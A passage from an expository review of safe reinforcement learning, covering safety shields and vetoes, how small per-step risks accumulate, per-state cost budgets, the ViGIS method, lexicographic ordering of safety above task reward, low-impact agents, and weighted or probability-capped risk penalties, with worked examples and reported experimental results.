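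In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded, although the average score rose from −129 to 340 with the shield. In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other vehicles. The researchers applied the shield only at the eight crossings nearest the exit, and the share of successful runs rose from 16 to 71 per cent.

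### How small risks add up

Neither kind of threshold limits the total risk of a run. As on the 20-section ramp, a minimum-cost safety table counts only the next risk each time. An action with a 5 per cent chance of harm therefore passes a threshold of 0.05 at every step, and an agent that takes it 20 times has a probability of harm of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

After 50 such steps, the probability is about 0.92. To keep the total probability over 20 steps within 5 per cent, the designer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.0026. But the veto would then stop an agent from taking a single 5 per cent risk, even if it never took another risk.

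A veto with a limited lookahead can also miss later risks. Brorholt and colleagues built a simulated crossroads where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but may lead to harm. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no episode was unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

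Whether a risk is acceptable can depend on what the agent has already done. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a route with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent chooses between a safe action and one with a 10 per cent risk. The third carries a 10 per cent risk whatever the agent does. If the limit on total risk is 20 per cent, the agent can take one of the optional risks, for a total of 19 per cent, but not both, which would bring the total to 27.1 per cent. Whether the risky action is acceptable at the second stage therefore depends on the choice made at the first, and a safety table records that choice only if the state includes it.

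### Why a veto cannot allow every safe policy

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no veto, even one that takes the past into account, can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that already stays within it.

The proof uses a coin toss. After either heads or tails, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that leads to certain harm. The limit on total risk is 0.5. An agent that chooses the harmful action only after heads, or only after tails, meets the limit exactly. An agent that chooses it after both has a total risk of 1.

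Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent chooses harm. The veto has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If it blocks harm after heads, it interferes with an agent that chooses harm only after heads, which is within the limit. If it allows harm after heads, it must block harm after tails to enforce the limit, so it interferes with an agent that chooses harm only after tails. This conflict doesn't arise when the limit is 0, because then no acceptable agent ever takes a risk.

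One rule that Heck and colleagues propose keeps a running total of the extra risk an agent has taken, weighting each risk by the probability of reaching the point where it arose. The rule allows every acceptable policy but can't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. In the coin example, the total is 0.5 after heads and 0.5 after tails, so the rule allows harm in both cases.

A stricter method starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it considers the agent's choices one at a time and adds each to the allowed list only if the worst policy possible under the list, with that choice included, still meets the limit. In the coin example, adding the first harmful choice permanently rules out the other. The method waits until the episode ends because updating the list during an episode can break the guarantee that the agent stays within the limit.

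Heck and colleagues tested these rules on agents that pursued reward without regard to safety. One managed a device's power supply and the other delivered goods by drone.

| Rule | Power: total risk (limit 0.05) | Power: actions allowed | Drone: total risk (limit 0.2) | Drone: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0 | 77% | 0 | 21% |
| Fixed margin above the safest | 0.479 | nearly all | 0.240 | nearly all |
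| List updated after each episode | 0.047 | 84% | 0.160 | 54% |

The fixed margin left the risk as high as with no veto. The updated list kept both agents within the limit and allowed more actions than the most cautious rule, but it requires knowing the transition probabilities exactly.

### Giving each state its own cost budget

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single threshold with a separate budget L(s) for each state. It is the most cost that the agent may expect to incur from that state to the end of the run. They call L a Lyapunov function, after a tool from control theory that tracks a quantity, such as energy, that a system steadily uses up. The budget is 0 once the run is over and at most the overall limit d in the starting state. In every state before the end of the run, including the starting state, the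 policy must satisfy

Σ_a π(a | s) [ c(s,a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

The expected cost of the current step plus the expected budget of the next state must therefore be at most the current budget. The starting budget covers the first step's expected cost and the next state's expected budget, which covers the second step's expected cost and the budget after that. The same holds for every later step, so the expected total cost of the run is at most the starting value of L, and therefore at most d.

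To find suitable budgets, Chow and colleagues start with a policy that meets the limit, such as the minimum-cost policy. They can divide the unused part of the limit equally over the expected number of steps. Each state's budget is the policy's expected cost from that state onward, plus the shares for the remaining steps. The agent finds the best policy that fits these budgets, then uses that policy to recalculate them. Every new policy meets the limit and earns at least as much reward as the one before.

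Suppose a path has 20 sections, each with a safe move and a risky one, and the limit on expected harmful events is 0.05 for the whole path. Each risky move causes 0.05 harmful events on average, and both moves lead to the next section. The safest policy causes no harmful events, so the limit can be divided equally, giving each section 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The remaining limit is 0.05 at the start, 0.0475 in the second section and 0.0025 in the last. In each section the agent can take the risky move with probability 0.05, because 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The expected number of harmful events over the whole path is then 0.05, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.05 would allow the risky move every time and raise the expected number to 1.

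The starting policy can affect the result. Suppose the risky move gives a small reward in the first 19 sections and a large one in the last. The best plan is to save the whole budget for the last section, but the first round of the calculation uses a share in every section, which leaves nothing to reallocate in the second round. Chow and colleagues prove that the budgets permit an optimal policy if the starting policy is close enough to optimal, but this condition is hard to check in advance.

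One experiment compared the budget method with a simpler rule that divides the limit by the longest possible run and applies the result at every step. An agent crossed a 25 × 25 grid scattered with obstacles. The limit was an average of five hits per run, and a run could last up to 200 steps. The simpler rule therefore allowed an expected 0.025 hits per step, even on routes that took far fewer than 200 steps. It met the limit but earned barely more reward than the cautious starting policy. The version of the budget method that improved one policy at a time met the limit at every density of obstacles and performed well. A second version, which updated the values directly, also met the limit but earned less reward as the obstacles became denser.

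The budget can also travel with the agent. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, add the remaining budget to the state and let the agent decide how to divide it among its possible next actions. If the agent's proposed probabilities would cost more than the budget, the method mixes in the safest action just often enough to bring the average down. On the journey with a short and a long route, an agent with a budget of 0.05 that proposes the short route would spend 0.1. The method therefore substitutes the long route with probability

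(0.1 − 0.05) / (0.1 − 0) = 0.5

This gives the randomised policy, which has an expected reward of 8, compared with 6 for the plain veto. An agent sent down the short route then has a budget of 0.1, and one sent down the long route has a budget of 0. The limit holds only on average, and errors in the learned cost estimates can push the expected cost above it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound on this excess that depends on how accurate the estimates are.

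### When every action is vetoed

If every action is blocked, the agent can take the action with the lowest predicted cost, stop and wait for help, or ignore the safety table and take the action with the highest task value. Brorholt and colleagues' margin rule is a compromise in which the agent considers only the actions that are nearly the safest and takes the one with the highest task value.

An agent that often has to fall back may take more risk than its threshold allows. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' tests, an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random. The veto relied mostly on the margin rule, because the agent needed a lot of data to learn how the other aircraft moved. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, above the threshold of 5 per cent.

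Many systems that replace a vetoed action use a fixed backup controller or pick a safe action at random. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that neither method accounts for the task, so a robot may swing back and forth at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck and never finish. Their agent checks several steps ahead whether its plan will trigger the shield. If so, it copies the nearby part of its task table, updates the copy in simulation with the shield active, and uses the copy to choose its next move. In their grid-world tests, even a short lookahead could be enough to find the best route.

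### ViGIS: learning safety first and the task second

Westley and Rens' Violation-Guided Identification of Safety (ViGIS) shows how much the fallback can matter. It first works out which actions are safe in each state, then runs ordinary Q-learning with only those actions. The first phase has two versions.

The precomputed version, ViGIS-P, needs to know the transition probabilities. For each constraint i, it adds up the probabilities of all next states that break the constraint, which gives P_i(s,a), and subtracts the designer's tolerance p_i. With k constraints, the predicted cost is

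V(s,a) = (1/k) Σ_i max(0, P_i(s,a) − p_i)

This method predicts costs only one step ahead. The program checks every next state for every action in every state, so the work grows with the square of the number of states. A 20 × 20 maze with four actions and two constraints takes about 1.28 million calculations.

The learned version, ViGIS-L, doesn't need the transition probabilities. The agent explores a simulation without any task, starting each trial in a random state and stopping after a set number of actions. It learns a safety table with the minimum-cost update, so the table's entries include harm further ahead. These entries are sums over many steps and can exceed 1, so the designer can't choose a threshold as if the entries were probabilities. Westley and Rens rescale the tables empirically and leave an analytical solution to future work.

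The two versions also treat tolerances differently. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of breaking the only constraint, and the tolerance is 10 per cent. The precomputed cost is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. The learned version subtracts the tolerance once the outcome is known, so it records 0.9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.09. The difference disappears when the tolerances are 0, as in the taxi experiment.

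In that experiment, a simulated taxi had to reach the exit of a 10 × 10 grid while avoiding up to four hazards: cliffs, crime, potholes and storms. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped to each side with probability 0.1. It lost 1 point for every ordinary move and received a further penalty for breaking a constraint. These penalties also affected the values in the task table, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the veto.

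Westley and Rens compared ViGIS with ordinary Q-learning and with β-pessimistic Q-learning, an earlier method that estimates the next state's value from a mixture of its best and worst action values. The table shows the results, averaged over 30 runs, with all four hazards and a ViGIS threshold of 0.

| Method | Violations per trial |
|---|---|
| ViGIS-L, learned | 0.20 |
| ViGIS-P, precomputed | 0.71 |
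| β-pessimistic Q-learning | about 1.51 |

ViGIS-P had 53 per cent fewer violations than the pessimistic method, and ViGIS-L had about 87 per cent fewer. Ordinary Q-learning earned far more reward than any of these three methods. Reward under ViGIS was much less stable than under the pessimistic method.

The taxi still broke constraints at a threshold of 0, which should have ruled out every risky action. Westley and Rens traced these violations to two squares at corners where the cliff and crime areas met. Even the safest moves from there, up or to the right, had a 10 per cent chance of breaking a constraint, so every action was vetoed. The agents then fell back on the action with the highest expected reward. The figure of 0.71 largely measures how often the taxi reached those corners and what the fallback did there. ViGIS-L probably did better because its table takes later harm into account,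 so the agent could steer the taxi away from the corners.

The researchers then compared three fallbacks. Taking the action with the lowest predicted cost led to fewer violations than taking the one with the highest expected reward. Taking no action avoided violations entirely, but partly because the taxi gave up the trip whenever it reached one of the corners. A real vehicle would then need someone to move it.

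ViGIS did better in a game where the agent fully controlled its own movements. The agent, a bank robber, had to take money from a vault and return to the entrance while a guard wandered at random. Both versions of ViGIS avoided the guard in every trial and earned high rewards by the end of training. Their reward curves were almost identical, as would be expected if both had found the same set of safe actions.

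In the last test, Westley and Rens replaced both tables with neural networks. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart within 0.5 units of the centre. ViGIS-L averaged 5.65 violations per trial, about 29 per cent fewer than the 7.92 of a similar agent without a veto. The agent without the veto earned slightly more reward after about 350 trials. The threshold was again 0, so even a small error in the safety network's estimate could determine whether an action was blocked.

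## Ranking safety above the task

A lexicographic ordering compares actions first on safety and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. In a strict ordering, two actions tie only if their predicted costs are equal. In a thresholded ordering, they also tie if both costs are within the threshold.

### The clipping rule

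Researchers usually write the rule with a safety value Q₁, where higher is safer, and a threshold τ. The agent computes min(τ, Q₁(s,a)) for each action, so safety beyond the threshold makes no difference. It then takes the action with the highest task value among those that tie for the highest result. Gábor and colleagues capped the hungry ass's food this way.

For a safety table of costs, Q₁ = −Q_safe and τ = −δ, and the steps become:

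1. Compute the clipped cost max(δ, Q_safe(s,a)) for every action.
2. Keep the actions that tie for the lowest clipped cost.
3. Take the one with the highest Q_task(s,a).

The table applies the rule to the journey with a short and a long route, on a clear day and in a storm that makes every option dangerous. The threshold is 0.05.

| Action | Q_task | Q_safe, clear day | Clipped cost | Q_safe, storm | Clipped cost |
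|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Long route | 6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the clear day, the long route and waiting tie at 0.05, so the agent takes the long route, which has the higher task value. In the storm, no action is within the threshold, so clipping changes nothing and the agent waits, which is the least harmful option. The rule therefore excludes actions over the threshold when at least one action is within it, and otherwise picks the least harmful action.

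The drawback is that the agent gives the task almost no weight once every action exceeds the threshold. If the long route had a predicted cost of 0.201 in the storm, the agent would still wait, giving up 6 units of reward to reduce the predicted cost by 0.001.

### Ties and slack

Under a strict ordering, the task table affects the agent's choice only when safety estimates tie, and estimates learned from experience rarely do. Suppose that after some training the estimated harm is 0.0003 for the long route and 0.0001 for waiting, although both true values are 0. The agent waits, whatever the task table contains. Exact ties do survive in a safety table whose entries all start at 0, because an action that can never lead to harm keeps its entry of 0. A neural network's estimates for two harmless actions will usually differ slightly.

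A threshold solves the problem by treating small costs as equal. Slack, which Brorholt and colleagues use as their fallback, instead allows a margin above the safest action. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a traveller. A threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes, while slack allows a journey up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible. A designer who doesn't know how much safety is achievable can still choose a slack.

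Slack limits what the agent gives up at each step, but the losses add up. If the agent always takes an action whose predicted cost is within σ of the lowest, its expected discounted cost exceeds the minimum by at most

σ / (1 − γ_c)

With σ = 0.01 and γ_c = 0.99, the excess can be as large as 1. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues prove this bound and show that it can't be improved. Their example has one state and two actions, one of which is worse by σ at every step, and the agent may take the worse one forever. Without discounting, the bound is infinite.

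### Clipping the stored values

Gábor and colleagues clip the values stored in the table as well as those the agent compares. In terms of cost, their update is

Q̂(s,a) ← max(δ, c + γ_c Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a) min_b Q̂(s′,b))

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this update only approximates the correct clipped values. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of leading to a state with a cost of 0 and a 20% chance of leading to one with a cost of 0.2. Its true cost is 0.04, which is within the threshold of 0.05. But the table stores the first state's cost as 0.05, so the update gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, which exceeds the threshold.

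Errors in a neural network make this worse. In a safe state, the stored cost should be exactly 0.05. With γ_c = 0.99, overestimating the next state's cost by just over 0.0005 pushes the new value above the threshold. Underestimates don't cancel this, because the clipping removes them.

Li and Czarnecki therefore store unclipped values and apply slack only when the agent chooses. The higher-ranked objectives set a mask for updating the lower-ranked tables. In their simulation, a car learned to drive on multilane roads and through intersections, and then drove on a ring road without further training. When the car explored for one objective, it picked a random action from those the more important objectives allowed. A hand-written rule can also replace any of the learned tables, because each objective only has to supply a set of acceptable actions.

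### Why the Bellman equation fails

Q-learning relies on the Bellman optimality equation, which gives the value of an action under the best policy:

Q\*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q\*(s′,b) ]

The equation assumes that the best way to continue from s′ doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A threshold on the total cost of a run breaks this assumption, as it does on Heck and colleagues' three-stage route. Tercan and Prabhu give the example of a driver whose employer repays road tolls up to a fixed budget, so the driver wants the most enjoyable trip within that budget.

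Suppose the budget is $20 and two roads lead to a city, one with a $5 toll and the other with a $15 toll. From the city, a $10 toll road leads to the coast and a free road leads to a dull suburb. An agent that has paid $5 should go to the coast, but one that has paid $15 should take the free road. The table has only one row for the city, so it can't represent both choices. If the agent compares only future tolls with the $20 budget, it always goes to the coast, and it spends $25 in total if it took the $15 road.

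Tercan and Prabhu credit Peter Vamplew and others with discovering, in a 2011 paper, that thresholded Q-learning fails when the agent incurs costs along the way.

They also describe a failure that occurs even when the first-ranked objective depends only on where the run ends. A safety requirement can have this form, for example if a drone must always return to its base. In their maze, the agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad squares. The goal is two squares above the start, with a bad square in between. The direct path takes two moves and the detour takes four. Reaching the goal gives a reward R, discounted by γ per move.

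With discounting and a threshold of R, only the move into the goal meets the threshold. Everywhere else the agent maximises the first objective alone, so it takes the direct path across the bad square. Without discounting, every move is worth R because the agent can still reach the goal later. All moves then tie, and the agent can avoid the bad square by wandering forever.

Slack doesn't solve the problem either. With R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the direct path is worth 9 at the start and the detour 7.29, so the slack must be at least 1.71 to allow the detour. On the last square before the goal, finishing is worth 10 and delaying by one move is worth 9, so a slack of 1.71 also allows the delay, and another on the next move. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that a suitable slack exists only if γ is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose a value close to 1.

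A longer maze has four rows of bad squares, and each detour adds two moves. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5 and the middle two a penalty of 4, so a designer might want the agent to avoid only the first and last. No single threshold can achieve this. The value of reaching the goal rises as the agent approaches it, so a threshold low enough to allow the first detour also allows all the later ones. A single slack value fails too. A detour gives up more value near the goal, so a slack large enough for the last detour also allows all the earlier ones.

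Tercan and Prabhu tried to repair the method by basing the first table on the actions that the agent would take after considering both objectives, but this made the values cycle. At first, delaying next to the goal looks acceptable because the agent would finish on the next move. Once delay is acceptable, however, the agent may delay repeatedly, so the value of delaying falls below the threshold. The agent then finishes promptly again, and the value rises. A safety table computed for the task policy with vetoed actions removed risks the same instability. A buffer around the threshold can keep the agent's behaviour steady, but the result then depends on the table's initial values.

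### Two alternatives to thresholded Q-learning

Tercan and Prabhu's main alternative is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. It estimates how a small change in each policy parameter would affect the total return, then moves the parameters in the direction of improvement. The threshold applies to the return of a whole run, so the method needs neither a Bellman equation nor a separate threshold for each state.

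The method improves the first objective until it meets its threshold, then improves the second while avoiding changes that would harm the first. It does this by replacing the second objective's direction of improvement with the nearest direction within 90° − Δ of the first objective's. If Δ is 0, the new direction may be at right angles to the first objective's. An infinitely small step in that direction would not harm the first objective, but real steps are larger and can still reduce it, so Tercan and Prabhu use a positive Δ as a safety margin.

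Tercan and Prabhu tested the method with ten training runs on each of two mazes where thresholded Q-learning fails. In the first maze, limiting the penalties collected along the way took priority over minimising travel time, and seven runs found a policy that succeeded in 90 per cent of test episodes. In the second, reaching the goal took priority over avoiding bad squares, and only four runs found such a policy. The method avoids the theoretical obstacle, but its results were unreliable even on these small mazes. They used REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, and suggest that a more stable one would help.

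The other option keeps Q-learning and adds the remaining budget to the state, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. The city in the toll example then has one row for a driver with $15 left and another for a driver with $5 left, so the table can hold a different choice for each. At the end of the trip, the agent's reward is the pleasure of the destination if it stayed within budget, and a penalty proportional to the overspending if it didn't. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this single reward ranks complete trips in the same order as the original two objectives, and ordinary convergence proofs apply.

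The extra rows slow learning, and the reward can mislead the agent early in training. Until the agent learns to stay within budget, every trip ends in a penalty, so it may learn to avoid finishing. With several ranked constraints, the designer also has to find out how many the agent can satisfy together, which may mean solving a series of separate problems.

### When strict ordering converges

Skalse and colleagues avoid the Bellman failure by returning to a nearly strict ordering. Their agent keeps the actions whose safety value is within a very small tolerance of the best, then chooses among them by task value. The tolerance absorbs estimation errors and isn't meant to permit any real loss of safety. The task table uses a masked update over the same actions.

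They prove that the agent converges to a policy that is as safe as possible and, among the policies that are equally safe, earns the most reward. The proof has five conditions:

1. The numbers of states and actions are finite.
2. All rewards and costs are bounded.
3. Either every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
4. Exploration and learning rates meet the same requirements as in ordinary Q-learning.
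5. The tolerance is above 0 but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions in the same state.

The last condition must exclude differences of 0, since otherwise no tolerance would meet it when two actions tie. The condition ensures that the agent eventually treats only truly equal actions as ties. The set of allowed actions then stops changing, so the task table can converge, as it can with a mask from a minimum-cost safety table.

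The third condition also rules out the undiscounted maze in which the agent wanders forever. But the theorem doesn't solve the problem Tercan and Prabhu pose, because under a strict ordering the agent never takes a longer route to the goal for the sake of a lower-ranked objective. A strict ordering suits a designer who wants the safest possible behaviour, rather than one who would accept a 5 per cent risk.

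In practice, nobody knows the smallest difference between true values before training. Skalse and colleagues show that for any tolerance σ and a shared discount factor γ, the final policy falls short of the ideal one by at most σ/(1 − γ) on each of the two highest-ranked objectives, though it may keep changing within these limits. This guarantee covers an agent with one safety table and one task table, but it doesn't extend to a third objective, which can end up with any value.

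Letting the tolerance shrink to 0 can fail as a remedy if the tolerance shrinks faster than the estimation errors. Two equally safe actions then keep looking different, and the agent wrongly excludes one from the task update. Skalse and colleagues expect a very slow decrease to work, but they haven't proved it.

The theorem applies only to the final policy, not to training, when the agent must keep trying dangerous actions. Skalse and colleagues also tested neural-network versions against three methods for constrained problems, running each ten times. On a cart-and-pole task with a restricted area, the version based on Q-learning earned the most reward of the methods that learned safe behaviour. On a large grid where the agent was pushed in a random direction on one move in ten, the Q-learning version was the safest method but earned no reward. Two policy-gradient versions earned the most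 reward on the grid and were about as safe as most of the other methods.

In the third test, a car had to cross an intersection in dense traffic. None of the methods learned to avoid collisions better than a random driver, but they still got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent makes progress on the second objective when the first is too hard. In a real car, this would be a poor outcome, and a designer might prefer the car to stop.

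### Low-impact agents

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, applied lexicographic rules to side effects, such as a robot knocking things over on its way to a goal. The designer can't list every possible side effect in advance, so their agent measures how much it has disturbed its surroundings. If I(s) is the amount of disturbance in state s, the cost of a step is the change it makes:

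c = I(s′) − I(s)

In a task where the agent carries bottles, the disturbance I is 1 if a bottle is lying on the floor and 0 otherwise. Dropping a bottle adds a penalty of 1 and picking it up again adds −1, so an agent that cleans up after itself has a total penalty of 0. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total penalty so far is always the current disturbance minus the starting disturbance. The agent can read this from the current state and, unlike the driver with the toll budget, doesn't need a record of past penalties. Vamplew and colleagues list this simpler state as one of the advantages of their measure.

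They compared several rules based on lexicographic ordering with an ordinary Q-learning agent. One rule applies a threshold to the safety objective and then maximises task performance. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) also describes a version that sets a threshold for every objective, including the task. The agent tries to reach all the thresholds before improving further, which protects whichever objective is doing worst.

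The four test environments are all small grids. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 25 for each bottle delivered or 50 for reaching the goal. A score hidden from the agent also subtracts penalties for lasting side effects.

- **UnbreakableBottles:** The agent delivers two bottles along a corridor. When it carries both at once, it may drop one, with a probability of 10 per cent on each square. The hidden penalty is 50 for each bottle left on the floor.
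- **BreakableBottles:** The task is the same, but a dropped bottle breaks and the agent can't pick it up.
- **Sokoban:** A box blocks the way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it is stuck, or take more steps and push it aside reversibly. The hidden penalty is 25 for each wall that the box touches at the end.
- **Doors:** The agent can walk round a corridor in 10 moves, go through doors in 6, or go through and close them behind it in 8. Leaving a door open carries a hidden penalty of 10.

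Smith and colleagues reran the thresholded safety rule with 5,000 training episodes and 100 repetitions in each environment. It performed optimally after training. The table compares its average hidden score during training with that of an agent that added the task and safety values with equal weight.

| Environment | Thresholded safety rule | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.09 | 28.76 |
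| BreakableBottles | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −14.97 |
| Doors | 3.87 | −0.47 |

The difference was largest in Sokoban. A box in the corner touches two walls, so the penalty of 50 cancels the reward for reaching the goal. The extra steps needed to keep the box out of the corner outweigh a side-effect cost of 1, so the equal-weight agent has reason to push it there.

Smith and colleagues then multiplied the task reward by factors from 0.01 to 100. The thresholded rule's score in Sokoban stayed between 10.77 and 10.88, because the rule doesn't trade reward off against side-effect penalties. The equal-weight agent matched it only when the task reward was 100 times smaller. But when they made the side-effect penalty 10 times smaller and left the threshold unchanged, the thresholded rule's score fell to −14.95, presumably because the penalty for moving the box no longer exceeded the threshold.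 A designer who uses this rule doesn't need to decide how much reward would justify a given harm, but does need to set a threshold that suits the scale of the penalties.

Training with the rule could also stall. Vamplew and colleagues found that an agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful when it reached a situation where the risk of exceeding the threshold was too high. They also found that noisy value estimates can disrupt such rules. Smith and colleagues saw the task score on BreakableBottles sometimes level off around episode 2,000 and catch up only around episode 4,000. They replaced the threshold with a smooth curve on which losses count more heavily as they grow. This raised the average score on BreakableBottles from 1.81 to 6.54, but lowered it in Sokoban from 10.76 to −10.29.

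## Making risky actions less likely instead of blocking them

Graded rules avoid the sharp jump at a threshold by making a larger predicted cost count more heavily against an action. They either lower the action's score or limit how often the agent takes it.

### Subtracting predicted cost from the score

Nana's rule, which Westley and Rens describe, takes the action with the highest value of

Q_task(s,a) − βU(s,a)

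Here U is a minimum-cost safety table with the same cost as in ViGIS-P, which is the average amount by which the probabilities exceed the designer's tolerances. Westley and Rens give the example of a taxi whose designer tolerates a 0.5 probability of a storm but only a 0.1 probability of entering a high-crime area. Suppose one street has a 0.4 probability of a storm and a 0.3 probability of entering a high-crime area. The storm risk is within its tolerance and counts as zero, while the crime risk exceeds its tolerance by 0.2, so the average is 0.1. If β is 50 and no violations follow later, the street loses 5 points.

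If the designer adds a third constraint that this street never breaks, the average falls to 0.067 and the deduction to 3.3, although the street is as dangerous as before. The designer therefore has to raise β whenever the list of constraints grows.

Under this rule, a riskier action beats a safer one if its extra task value is more than β times its extra predicted cost. This handles two cases that thresholds handle badly. In the storm, the agent using the ranking rule gave up 6 units of reward to reduce the predicted cost from 0.201 to 0.2. With β = 50, that reduction is worth only 0.05 units, so the agent takes the long route. An action with a predicted cost of 0.049 now needs more than 2.45 extra units of task value to beat a perfectly safe one, so a tiny reward is no longer enough.

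But the agent will accept any risk if the reward is large enough. With β = 50, it still prefers an action that makes harm certain if that action brings more than 50 extra units of reward. The rule also depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying them all by ten makes the agent accept ten times as much risk for the same trip.

Neither table's update uses β, so the designer can change β after training without relearning either table. The drawback is that the tables assume different later policies, which can lead the agent towards rewards it will later refuse. Westley and Rens test a veto instead of this rule in their experiments, but they suggest combining the two, so that the agent subtracts predicted cost when choosing among the actions that pass the veto.

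### Raising the weight until the risk reaches a limit

Geibel and Wysotzki let the agent find the weight itself. Their score puts the weight ξ on the task instead of on the risk:

ξQ_task(s,a) − Q_safe(s,a)

Dividing by ξ gives Nana's form with β = 1/ξ, so a small ξ means a cautious agent. The designer chooses a limit ω on the probability of harm, and the algorithm searches for the largest weight that respects it:

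1. Set ξ to 0 and learn the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy exceeds ω, the agent has found no way to meet the limit.
2. Raise ξ by a small step and continue learning from the existing tables until the policy settles.
3. Repeat until the risk exceeds ω in one of the states that the designer cares about, then keep the best policy that met the limit.

Both tables assume that the agent will follow the same policy in later steps. After each step, the agent finds the action with the highest combined score in the next state, breaking ties by task value, and uses that action's entries to update both tables. For a fixed weight, the tables therefore estimate the reward and risk of the same behaviour. This avoids the mismatch in Nana's rule, but the agent has to relearn both tables whenever the weight changes.

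On the journey with a short and a long route, the search starts with the long route because it has the same risk as waiting and a higher task value. The short route scores higher once ξ passes 0.025, where 10ξ − 0.1 exceeds 6ξ. Switching to it would make the risk jump from 0 to 0.1, so if the limit is 0.05, the algorithm keeps the long route.

A weighted sum can also miss a good policy that a veto would find. Suppose a middle route has a reward of 7.5 and a 0.05 probability of harm. It meets the limit and earns more than the long route. But its weighted sum is higher than the long route's only if ξ is above 0.033, and higher than the short route's only if ξ is below 0.02, so no weight selects it. A veto with a threshold of 0.05 does. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that their solutions are generally not the best ones within the limit, and they expect a separate weight for each state to improve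 them.

For a fixed weight and a finite number of states, the method converges if reward and risk have the same discount factor. It is then equivalent to subtracting a penalty of 1/ξ from the reward for entering an error state. The risk is a true probability of harm only if costs are undiscounted. For convergence, rewards must then be undiscounted too, and runs must reliably end. If only the rewards are discounted, the policy may oscillate, and in preliminary experiments it alternated between sensible policies. One remedy is to discount the risk during learning and keep a separate undiscounted estimate to decide when to stop raising the weight.

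The six-by-six grid task discounted rewards but not risk, so convergence was not guaranteed. The algorithm still converged, stopping at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the safest one and the most rewarding one. Risk was within the limit at all 25 squares outside the error states. The version with discounted risk found the same policy.

The feed tank was a harder test because the inflow varied at random. At each of 16 time steps, the controller chose one of 21 outflow rates. In the first version, only the tank level had limits. Geibel and Wysotzki compared two learned controllers with an optimisation method that Li, Wendt and others published in 2002. One learned controller observed the tank level, and the other fixed its whole schedule in advance. The table gives the total squared deviation from the target rate (lower is better), averaged over ten training runs for the learned controllers.

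| Controller | Permitted risk 20% | Permitted risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation method, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that observed the level did best, but it used information that the optimisation method did not. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one was better at the looser limit and worse at the stricter one. The main advantage of learning here is that it needs fewer assumptions. The optimisation method relied on linear equations and normally distributed inflows, while the learning agent needed only simulated or recorded experience.

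In a version that also limited the chemical concentrations, the lowest risk the agent could find was 6.2 per cent, so no weight would have met a limit of 5 per cent. Geibel and Wysotzki thought that measuring the inflow might lower the risk.

They also tried a method by Neuneier and Mihatsch that treats risk as variability in the return. Whatever its risk setting, it learned to hold the outflow at the target. That policy always earns the highest possible return, so the return doesn't vary, even though the tank often leaves its permitted range. A safety table predicts this harm because its cost signal is separate from the reward.

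### Capping the probability of an action

The agent can limit the probability of taking a risky action instead of changing the action's score. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* for problems in which dead ends are common and rewards are far away, a combination they call the bridge effect. In a video game, for example, a player who steps off a narrow bridge may fall for some time before losing a life. The player can do nothing during the fall to prevent this, and the game may not signal that the fatal step has already happened. An agent that explores at random keeps falling and seldom reaches the far side.

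*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) states a condition, called security, that limits how often an agent should take risky actions. If an action leads to immediate harm or a dead end with probability of at least λ, the agent should take it with probability of at most 1 − λ. For example, an action that is fatal 80 per cent of the time should be chosen at most 20 per cent of the time.

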